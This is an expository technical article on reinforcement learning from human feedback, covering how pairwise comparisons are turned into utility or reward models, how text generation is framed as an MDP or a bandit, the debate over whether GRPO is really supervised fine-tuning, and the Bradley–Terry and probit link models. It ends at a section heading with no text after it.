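# Learning a utility function from human comparisons so that standard reinforcement learning can train language models

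## Comparisons, utility functions and Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It became widely known after OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of post-training, which turns a network that only continues text into a usable assistant. RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. A newer, related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is used for problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

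Most RLHF uses comparisons, in which an annotator, usually a person but sometimes another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Standard reinforcement learning cannot use these comparisons directly, because its algorithms search for the behaviour that earns the highest total numerical reward, and a comparison does not give either response a number. Many methods therefore first fit a function that scores every response, so that the responses annotators preferred tend to score higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the score.

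When people are asked for rewards directly, the numbers they give tend to be arbitrary. In a study of medical treatment described by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the designers set the reward for a patient's death at −60. A doctor would put preventing the death above everything else. But classic reinforcement learning algorithms can't handle an infinitely negative reward, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note about the same study in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, so somebody has to choose a finite number. Similarly, a corner in football is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much.

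Learning a utility function also saves annotators time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could practically score. A function fitted to a modest number of comparisons can score the rest.

### A thermostat as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of step-by-step choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) defines it by six components: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$; a reward function $r(s,a)$; a probability distribution over starting states; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards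 count for less when it is below 1. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Lambert illustrates a Markov decision process with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The physics of the room determines the transitions, which the thermostat influences but does not control. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

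A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy for the thermostat turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F and off otherwise. Suppose, to have some figures, that the heater adds two degrees per step and that the room loses one degree without it. Starting from 65°F, this policy takes the room to 67, 69, 71 and then back to 70. Such a record of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$, is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

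$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The rewards for the four steps here are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) the return is 2, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it is $0.81 + 0.729$, or about 1.54. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over starting states and any randomness in the transitions and the policy.

### Preference, utility and reward

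That whole calculation depends on $r$, but a designer chose the two-degree tolerance and chose to treat 73°F as exactly as bad as 40°F. Without the reward, there is still a room, a heater and an occupant who can look back on two evenings and say which was more comfortable.

Her judgements make up a preference relation, where $\tau_1 \succeq \tau_2$ means that she finds the first evening at least as good as the second. She strictly prefers the first ($\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$) if this holds but the reverse does not, and she is indifferent if both hold. If neither holds, the two evenings are incomparable for her. For example, one may have been warmer and the other cheaper, and she has no view on how to trade comfort against money. Fürnkranz and colleagues build their framework around incomparability because a numerical reward rules it out, since any two returns are either equal or one exceeds the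 other. Real annotators also make mistakes, so Wirth and colleagues treat each recorded preference as a random draw, with some unknown probability $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$ that the annotator favours the first.

A utility function $U$ puts a number on each thing the annotator might compare. In the noiseless case it matches her preferences when

$$\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \iff U(\tau_1) > U(\tau_2).$$

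If she ranks three evenings A, B and C from best to worst, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 match her ranking, and so do 900, 7 and −3. For a matching utility function to exist, every pair must be comparable and her preferences must be transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If she instead prefers C to A, no three numbers will fit. Wirth and colleagues write that such a function always exists provided that no pair is incomparable, which leaves out the transitivity condition.

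A reward is narrower than a utility, since it is assigned to a single state and action, and an MDP algorithm uses it at every step. To connect comparisons, utilities and MDPs, Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function *generates* a set of preferences if the annotator prefers one stretch of behaviour to another whenever the first has the larger total reward. So when the utility of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, $U(\tau) = \sum_t U(s_t, a_t)$, each term can serve as the reward for its step, and the rest of the MDP needs no change.

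The procedure for converting comparisons into a utility function discards some of what annotators report. Christiano and colleagues let annotators say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left the incomparable pairs out of the data.

### Three routes from comparisons to a policy

Wirth and colleagues sort the existing methods by whether the program uses the comparisons to learn a policy directly, a model of pairwise preference, or a utility function.

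For the thermostat, learning a policy directly could mean keeping a few candidate rules that switch at 68, 70 or 72 degrees, running two of them on different evenings, asking the occupant which evening she preferred, and deriving new candidates from the winners. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used this approach in 2013 and 2014. Their method needs no score for any state or evening, but it needs many comparisons because a comparison of two policies cannot be reused for another two. Wilson and colleagues (2012) instead kept a probability distribution over policies and favoured those whose behaviour was close to the preferred trajectories and far from the rejected ones. Their method can reuse old comparisons, but it requires a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define in many domains. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that some researchers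 estimate a utility function instead because learning policies directly takes so many comparisons.

A model of pairwise preferences predicts which of two actions is better in a given state, such as whether "on" is better than "off" when the room is at 66°F. In the algorithm of Fürnkranz and colleagues, the program samples states, tries each available action several times in each one, follows the current policy from there and compares the outcomes. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, a separate classifier then learns to predict the winner for each pair of actions. The predictions count as votes, and the new policy takes the action with the most votes. Fürnkranz and colleagues defend this as a compromise between learning exact utilities and learning only a policy. They argue that picking the best action doesn't require exact utilities, but that a policy alone gives only one action and doesn't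 indicate the next best. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. A ranking of actions within one state also can't be used to compare values across states, so the comparisons must already take long-run consequences into account.

With a utility function, the program would learn a number for each temperature and heater setting, and then look for the policy with the highest expected total. The learned function can evaluate a new trajectory without going back to the annotator, but any errors in it pass into the policy. Most researchers accepted this tradeoff early. Of the fifteen entries in Wirth and colleagues' table of algorithms, eleven learn a utility function, two a preference model and two a policy. (The later survey by Kaufmann and colleagues describes Wirth and colleagues' survey as mainly about methods that do without a reward model, but the table does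 not support this.) Researchers then almost stopped using direct policy learning, until they took it up again for language models.

### Why "utility" and not "reward"

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is part of the task and stays fixed while the agent learns. A function fitted to comparisons is an estimate that changes as more comparisons come in. Wirth and colleagues call it a utility function partly to mark this difference. They add that the term may not mean quite the same thing as in economists' utility theory.

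*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) presents a robot-training method in which the estimate can change substantially. The method gives each kind of situation the robot meets a weight that reflects how much visiting that situation helps, relative to the behaviours the annotator has seen so far. A situation may get a high weight early in training because everything else the robot does is worse. Its weight can fall once better behaviour is available for comparison.

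Wirth and colleagues' other reason is that the learned function doesn't have to recover the annotator's true criterion, as long as it leads to the same best policy. The annotator may be applying a criterion that no reward in the given MDP could reproduce. Suppose the occupant of the room dislikes hearing the heater click on and off. The current temperature and heater setting don't show how often the heater has switched, so no function of them can count the clicks. Many functions can lead to the same best policy, because tripling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant to each one when all episodes have the same length. Christiano and colleagues used this freedom when they rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread.

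This standard is sensible, but the fitting step doesn't check whether the function meets it. The program fits $U$ to predict comparisons, then uses it to choose behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues say that researchers "tacitly" assume the function suits both uses, and warn that the discrepancy between them may lead to worse policies. Wirth and colleagues also acknowledge the gap. How well a utility function fits the comparisons has no clear relation, in general, to how well the resulting policy satisfies them, because the policy, unlike the utility function, also depends on the dynamics of the environment.

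Language model researchers now use these terms less strictly and call the neural network that computes the learned utility function a "reward model".

### From ranked robots to chat models

Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to two groups who independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. One was Fürnkranz and colleagues, in an early version of their work. The other was Akrour and colleagues, who wanted to train swarms of small robots without a simulator. In their method, a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, the program updates its estimate of how good a policy is, and the robot uses that estimate to produce the next candidate. The estimate is a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spends in each kind of situation, as recorded by its sensors and motors. The estimate is already a utility function learned from comparisons,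 but it scores a whole demonstration at once. To find better policies, Akrour and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which tries random variations and keeps the best, rather than an algorithm for MDPs.

Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the same basic approach as two later papers by Akrour's group. However, their annotators compared clips of one or two seconds instead of whole trajectories, so they could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They also replaced those papers' weighted sum of hand-coded features with a deep neural network that gave a reward for each observation and action. These rewards let them use existing reinforcement learning algorithms, one for Atari games and another for simulated robots. They trained the policy, collected comparisons and fitted the reward function at the same time, using the output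 of each process in the next.

Researchers soon applied the method to text. Lambert credits Ziegler and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) with formalising much of the present vocabulary, including learned reward models and the measure of how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues set the standard recipe in 2022 with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. They used about 10,000 worked examples to teach the model to answer questions, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

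The resulting pipeline has three steps. Developers start from a language model that already follows instructions, have it write several responses to each of many prompts, and collect annotators' comparisons of them. Next they fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its output changed to a single number. They fit it using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a larger gap between two scores means a higher probability that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. Then they train the language model itself as the policy, with either each token or the whole response as its action. The reward model scores the policy's responses to prompts, and a penalty is subtracted for drifting too far from the reference model, the version from before reinforcement learning. The algorithm then makes responses with higher net scores more likely. InstructGPT's developers went through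 these steps in sequence, whereas the leading models of 2026, by Lambert's account, go through many rounds of training.

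## Text generation as a Markov decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability (Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens). The software draws one of them, and the model repeats the process with the lengthened text. This loop contains most of the parts of an MDP, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The policy is the language model. An episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

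*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP without a reward function. RLHF uses the learned utility function as the reward, usually with one score for the finished response and zero for every step before it.

### A three-token reply

Sun and van der Schaar use the prompt "The color of the sky". Suppose the model continues with "is" and "blue" and then ends the sequence, and the reward model gives the result 1.5. With made-up probabilities, the episode looks like this:

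| State | Action | Probability of the action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color of the sky | is | 0.9 | 0 |
| The color of the sky is | blue | 0.5 | 0 |
| The color of the sky is blue | end of sequence | 0.8 | 1.5 |

All the randomness comes from the policy. Once the model has picked "blue", only one next state is possible, whereas after a thermostat turns the heater on, the room's next temperature is still uncertain.

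With no discounting, the return is 1.5 from every step. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training software sets $\gamma = 1$, which is safe because responses have a finite length. A lower value would favour short responses. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a final score of 1 is worth about 0.74 at the start of a 300-token response, but only about 0.05 at the start of a 3,000-token response. Researchers have hardly explored discounting as a way to control length.

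In practice the intermediate rewards are often not quite zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applies a penalty at each token for diverging from the reference model (the KL penalty), while the reward model's score comes only at the end.

### One choice instead of three

The same reply can also count as a single action. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines this response-level formulation alongside the token-level one. The state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends after one step, so there is no transition to specify. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the program receives a context, chooses one option (called an "arm") and gets one reward. InstructGPT's developers described their set-up as a "bandit environment".

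The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.36$ here. The number of arms is enormous. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $2 \times 10^{15}$ strings of three tokens, so even in the response-level formulation the model still has to build its choice one token at a time.

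For many algorithms it makes no difference which formulation the developer has in mind. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, raise or lower the log-probability of a sampled action in proportion to its return $R$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$R \, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The left side is the update for one large action, and the right side is the update for $T$ small ones, each credited with the full return. The two formulations lead to different updates when an algorithm gives different tokens different credit. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which InstructGPT's developers used, does this with a second network that estimates how well a partial response will turn out. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead samples several responses to a prompt, makes those that score above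 the group's average more likely and the others less likely, and gives every token in a response the same credit. Lambert therefore associates PPO with the MDP view and GRPO with the bandit view.

### The Markov property holds trivially

Using the temperature as the thermostat's state assumes that the next temperature depends only on the current one and the heater. This fails if the walls store heat, because two rooms at 68°F can then behave differently depending on how warm the afternoon was. A language model's state needs no such assumption, because it contains the whole prompt and every action since. Any process is Markov if its state includes its whole history, so the property isn't specific to language.

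The drawback is that no state recurs within a response, and two responses never reach the same state again once they differ. Each state after the first has exactly one predecessor, so the states form a tree. By contrast, many evenings pass through 68°F, so what a program learns about that temperature on one evening helps on the others. Dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, gains much of its efficiency from this overlap. A neural network can still generalise between similar passages of text, but that ability comes from the network, not the MDP.

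The theory of transitions is also of little use. Much of reinforcement learning deals with environments whose behaviour the agent has to discover, but here the developer knows that behaviour exactly. Kaufmann and colleagues call this the main appeal of the bandit formulation. The remaining problems are finding better responses and estimating the value of a partial response, which is the expected score if the model continues from there.

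The Markov property is no longer guaranteed when developers shorten the state. Some systems cut the context to a fixed window, and others replace earlier turns with a summary. If the discarded text affects the score, the remaining text is not a Markov state.

### Is it still reinforcement learning?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO, as DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model R1, keeps so little of the MDP that the training amounts to a form of supervised learning. They point to two structural assumptions. The state is just the sequence of past actions, and the reward comes only at the end, with the algorithm spreading it evenly over the tokens regardless of each token's contribution.

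Suppose GRPO samples five responses to a maths problem, and a verifier (a program that checks the final answer) gives one a reward of 1 and the rest 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.2, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.4. The correct response gets an "advantage" of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Samineni and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, citing findings that it has little effect on performance, and assume that the update is too small to trigger GRPO's limit on how far the policy can move at once. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the advantage can be taken outside the sum over tokens. The result is a weighted sum of the responses' log-probabilities, and training raises those of correct responses and lowers those of wrong ones.

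Supervised fine-tuning also raises the log-probabilities of the tokens in its examples. So GRPO amounts to repeatedly sampling responses from the current model, sorting them by correctness and fine-tuning on them, which Samineni and colleagues call filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

They tested the argument by replacing GRPO's advantages with constant weights. One version trained only on correct responses, another only on wrong ones, and a third on both with equal weight. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and Countdown asks for a way to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. These are the percentages of test problems that two small Qwen-2.5 models solved:

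| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B model | Countdown, 0.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model | Countdown, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Correct responses only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Wrong responses only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Both, equal weight | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

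Results on GSM8K are close, even for larger models. Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with equal-weight fine-tuning. On Countdown, the 1.5B model scored about five points lower with equal weights than with either version of GRPO, a larger gap than sampling error on 1,000 test problems would usually produce. Training only on wrong responses worked on GSM8K but failed completely on Countdown.

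The algebra seems right, but "supervised" is a loose description of the method that matches GRPO. Ordinary supervised learning imitates a fixed set of examples, whereas the equal-weight method samples new responses from the current model, scores them and makes the bad ones less likely. This is a policy-gradient algorithm for a bandit with rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. One could equally conclude that fine-tuning becomes reinforcement learning once it includes these steps.

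These additions seem to matter. On a synthetic counting problem with at most 100 training prompts, Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with a simpler form of filtered fine-tuning, which samples responses once from the untrained model and keeps only the correct ones. GRPO led by 8 to 11 percentage points on each of three sets of prompts. On one set it reached 77.8%, against 66.9% for fine-tuning and 67.3% for the untrained model. Resampling from the improved model, for three rounds in total, closed about 30% of that gap. Chaudhry says this does not contradict Samineni and colleagues, who resampled throughout training and also used wrong responses. The experiment covers one model and one task, and the fine-tuning data came mostly from easy prompts, so fine-tuning on a more balanced set might have done better.

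Another of Chaudhry's results supports Samineni and colleagues' view that this training mostly refines what a model can already do. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98% at least once, and the GRPO-trained models solved about 96%. GRPO made success on a single attempt much more likely but didn't widen the range of problems the model could solve.

### From a verifier to a learned utility

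Samineni and colleagues used only rewards from a verifier, but their points about the structure of the MDP also apply to a utility function learned from comparisons. The state is still the text so far, and the score applies to the whole response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, the reward was the reward model's output for a complete summary of a Reddit post.

The filtering carries over less easily to a learned utility, which does not divide responses into correct and incorrect. Suppose three responses score 2.1, 1.9 and −1.0. Their average is 1.0, so GRPO would make the first two more likely and the third less likely. If the third had scored 2.6, the average would be 2.2 and the first two would become less likely, even though their scores had not changed. The sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, and equal weights would ignore them. The update is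 still a weighted form of fine-tuning, but its weights depend on how accurately the reward model measures differences between responses.

Dropping the KL penalty is also riskier with a learned reward model than with a program that checks exact answers, because the reward model has more errors to exploit. InstructGPT's developers added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to exploit those errors. InstructGPT's PPO did not spread the reward evenly across tokens, although Samineni and colleagues' PPO results suggest that this makes little difference on short maths problems.

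### When one score per response is enough

Some tokens matter more than others, but giving every token the same credit does no harm on average. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They assume that each token has a true reward that nobody can observe, and that the response's score is the sum of these rewards, discounted if need be. Training on the score alone then gives the same expected gradient as training on the true token rewards.

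In the sky example, let the true rewards be 0.2 for "is", 1.0 for "blue" and 0.3 for stopping. A textbook algorithm would credit "blue" with 1.3, its own reward plus what came after. The response-level method credits it with the full 1.5. But the model had already earned the extra 0.2 before it chose "blue", and would have kept it whichever token it chose. An amount $c(s)$ that depends only on the state has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all possible tokens always add up to 1:

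$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, c(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = c(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0.$$

The condition on the score is weak, because any score can be written as a sum of token rewards, if necessary by putting all of it on the last token. A more serious limitation is that the theorem holds only on average over samples. In a single sample, a good early token is penalized for a later mistake, and correcting this takes many more samples. Equal credit for every token therefore leads to correct but slow learning, especially for long responses.

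Samineni and colleagues also criticise GRPO's length normalisation, which the theorem does not cover. In its original form, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.5 gets −0.005 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.0005 if it has 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less. In their Countdown run, wrong responses first became shorter and then much longer, while training on correct responses alone kept lengths fairly steady. They attribute this to the structure of the MDP, but the division seems to change the objective instead, in effect from the advantage to the advantage per token, and developers can remove it without changing the MDP. The division may also not be the only cause of longer responses, since Chaudhry's GRPO runs normalised over tokens instead of over each response, and those models still wrote longer responses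 than the untrained one.

Token-level credit assignment methods try to estimate how much each part of a response contributed, and can be seen as ways to reduce the noise. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a method that divides a learned reward among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each token. He and colleagues propose restarting generation from several points in a response and comparing the average scores that follow. They expect methods that judge partial responses, including PPO, to have an advantage over GRPO if developers can train them well.

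This matters more for longer responses. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) puts a typical early RLHF response at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per response on problems from a mathematics competition, with a single judgment for the whole response.

### When the environment writes part of the text

When an agent searches the web or runs code, some of the text in its context comes from tools. The model produces a turn, a tool returns text, and the model reads that text before its next turn. Zhang models this as a partially observed decision process, in which the action is a whole turn and the tool's reply may depend on web pages or files that the transcript does not show. Episodes run from ten to more than a hundred turns. In one software engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

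When the transcript includes replies from outside the model, such as tool output, the state is no longer just a sequence of the model's own actions. If the state is the full transcript, the Markov property still holds, because the transcript and the latest action fix the probability of each possible reply. But the transitions are now random and not known in advance. Restarting from an earlier point is also harder. If an agent has deleted a file, going back to the earlier transcript does not restore it, so a method that compares alternative turns must also restore the files. The bandit description no longer fits, since the model cannot choose a complete transcript when a tool writes part of it. Lambert suggests that discounting may become relevant again for such agents, because their steps are separate decisions with different long-term consequences.

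Even so, the update hardly changes. The probability of a transcript is the product of the model's probabilities and the environment's. The environment's probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. In *PACT* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, the loss therefore leaves out the tokens that tools return. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a multi-turn version of GRPO that gives the same advantage to every token the model generates in an episode. This is still weighted fine-tuning on the model's own samples, even though the problem is clearly sequential, so we can't tell from the form of the update whether a problem is a bandit.

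Experiments suggest that multi-turn training teaches something that shows up only over a sequence of steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after GRPO on a coding task and on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. They scored each model's next action in the same situations. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of those in FrozenLake. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it did better in 67.3% and 65.7%, respectively. It was also more likely to finish the task after the mistake, succeeding 38.5% of the time in coding and 51.3% in FrozenLake, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the model before GRPO.

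Recovery uses up turns, so the benefit of training depended on how many the model had. With all its turns, the trained 4B model solved 59.0% of the coding tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the untrained model. Unlike in Chaudhry's single-turn result, training therefore extended what the model could solve given repeated attempts. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse than the untrained one, solving 29.2% of the tasks compared with 34.0%. Varying the turn limit during training raised success under the tightest limit by about 7.5 points on average, without reducing it under the full limit.

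In FrozenLake, more precise credit helped. Positions in the game recur, so Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move by dynamic programming, and using these values as rewards kept performance steadier when turns were scarce. They had no exact values for a benchmark of calls to software functions, where methods that estimated finer credit did about as well as GRPO under tight limits. He and colleagues' expectation about PPO did not clearly hold either. With all turns available, PPO beat GRPO on two of the four tasks and lost on the other two, for both sizes of model. *TRACE* (2026) reports larger gains from a method that estimates credit for each turn, which raised a 4B model from 7.2 to 35.6 on a difficult search benchmark. That comparison is with the untrained model, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the finer credit.

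Zhu and colleagues scored every finished episode with a program. If a utility function learned from comparisons gave the scores instead, its errors would add to the noise from spreading one score over dozens of turns.

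## How comparisons become a number for each response

A comparison shows that an annotator preferred response A to response B, but not by how much. A reward model still has to give each response a number. Most reward models rely on the assumption that annotators choose less consistently when two responses are close in utility. Under that assumption, the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer A to B indicates how much higher A's utility is.

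### The Bradley–Terry model

Bradley and Terry proposed the standard version of this assumption in 1952, and statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams from match results. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what it requires when the "players" are responses and the "matches" are annotators' judgements. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed utility $U(x,y)$. The annotator perceives this utility with some error $\varepsilon$, and picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ when

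$$U(x,y_1) + \varepsilon_1 > U(x,y_2) + \varepsilon_2.$$

Suppose the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such errors follows the standard logistic distribution, so

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = P\big(\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 < U(x,y_1) - U(x,y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(U(x,y_1) - U(x,y_2)\big),$$

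where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Put another way, the odds that $y_1$ wins are $e$ raised to the power of the gap in utility.

If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between their utilities is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If B also beats C 75% of the time, that gap is 1.10 too. Gaps add up, so A is $2 \ln 3 = \ln 9$ ahead of C. That gives odds of 9 to 1, so the predicted win rate for A over C is 90%. If C's utility is set to 0, B's is 1.10 and A's is 2.20. Comparing A with C directly can test the prediction. If A beat C only 70% of the time, no three utilities could reproduce all three win rates under this formula.

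### Fitting the utility function

Training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ for the loser, this means minimising the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = U_\theta(x,y_w) - U_\theta(x,y_l).$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla U_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla U_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

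Each training step raises the winner's utility and lowers the loser's. The step is weighted by $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the probability the model gave to the other response winning. If the model gave the two responses equal utility, the weight is 0.5. It is 0.25 if the winner was already 1.10 ahead and 0.75 if the winner was 1.10 behind.

If A won 75 of 100 comparisons with B, the steps cancel out when A's utility is $\ln 3$ higher than B's. At that gap, the 75 wins push the utilities apart with a total weight of $75 \times 0.25 = 18.75$, and the 25 losses pull them together with a total weight of $25 \times 0.75 = 18.75$. If A had won all 100, nothing would pull the utilities together, so the training loss would keep falling as the gap grew. The final gap would then depend on when training stopped and on what the network had learned from other pairs.

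In practice nobody observes the 75%. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different chatbots. There, 130 models had taken part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A response in a reward-modelling dataset usually appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

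A reward model avoids this problem by scoring features that many responses share. The network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ (4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and its last layer takes a weighted sum. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that fitting the last layer is then a logistic regression on the difference between the winner's list and the loser's. The win frequencies come from many pairs that differ in similar ways. For example, if responses that open with an apology lose 75% of otherwise similar comparisons, an opening apology will lower a response's score by about 1.10.

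Sun and colleagues prove that such a network approaches the true utility, up to a constant, as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right and that utility varies smoothly with the features. The guarantee is weakest for pairs where one response is very likely to be preferred, because small errors in that probability become large errors in utility. Raising the probability from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the utility gap, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. They therefore advise comparing responses that are close in utility. But annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap is large, so they also advise making responses more varied, and developers have to balance the two.

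### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on differences in utility. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change any predicted probability, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. So a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't mean the model answered the first one better. This rarely matters for training the policy, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the average update unchanged. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to each other. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons, although most datasets don't include them.

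The scale is also a convention. If the annotators' errors have spread $b$, the formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{U(x,y_1) - U(x,y_2)}{b}\right),$$

and the comparisons reveal only the ratio of the gap to $b$. Suppose A is 2 units better than B. Careful annotators with $b=1$ pick A 88% of the time, while careless ones with $b=2$ pick it 73% of the time. The usual loss assumes $b=1$, so it gives a gap of 2 for the first group and 1 for the second, though the responses are the same. A fitted gap of 1.10 means that annotators choose the better response three times out of four, and nothing more.

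The curve that turns a gap in utility into a probability is called the link function, and the logistic curve is only one option. Thurstone had proposed normally distributed errors in 1927, which give the probit link $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution. According to Sun and colleagues, the logistic version became more popular because it fitted game results better and made the mathematics easier. These are the gaps that each link infers from the same win rate:

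| Win rate | Logistic gap | Probit gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.24 |

For win rates up to about 90%, the logistic and probit links are nearly the same curve once rescaled. From the two 75% win rates above, the probit link predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, while the logistic link predicts 90%. For win rates near 100%, the logistic link infers much larger utility gaps than the probit link does.

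*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) uses simulations to measure how assuming the wrong link affects the estimates. When the errors were standard logistic, as Bradley–Terry assumes, its estimates were usually more accurate than those of a method that makes no assumption about the link. When the errors were normal, one Bradley–Terry estimate was off by more than 0.16, while the more flexible method had almost no bias. Some of this bias is harmless, because errors with a different spread multiply all the estimates by a common factor. A change in the relative sizes of the gaps between estimates is more serious.

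### When the wrong link picks the wrong policy

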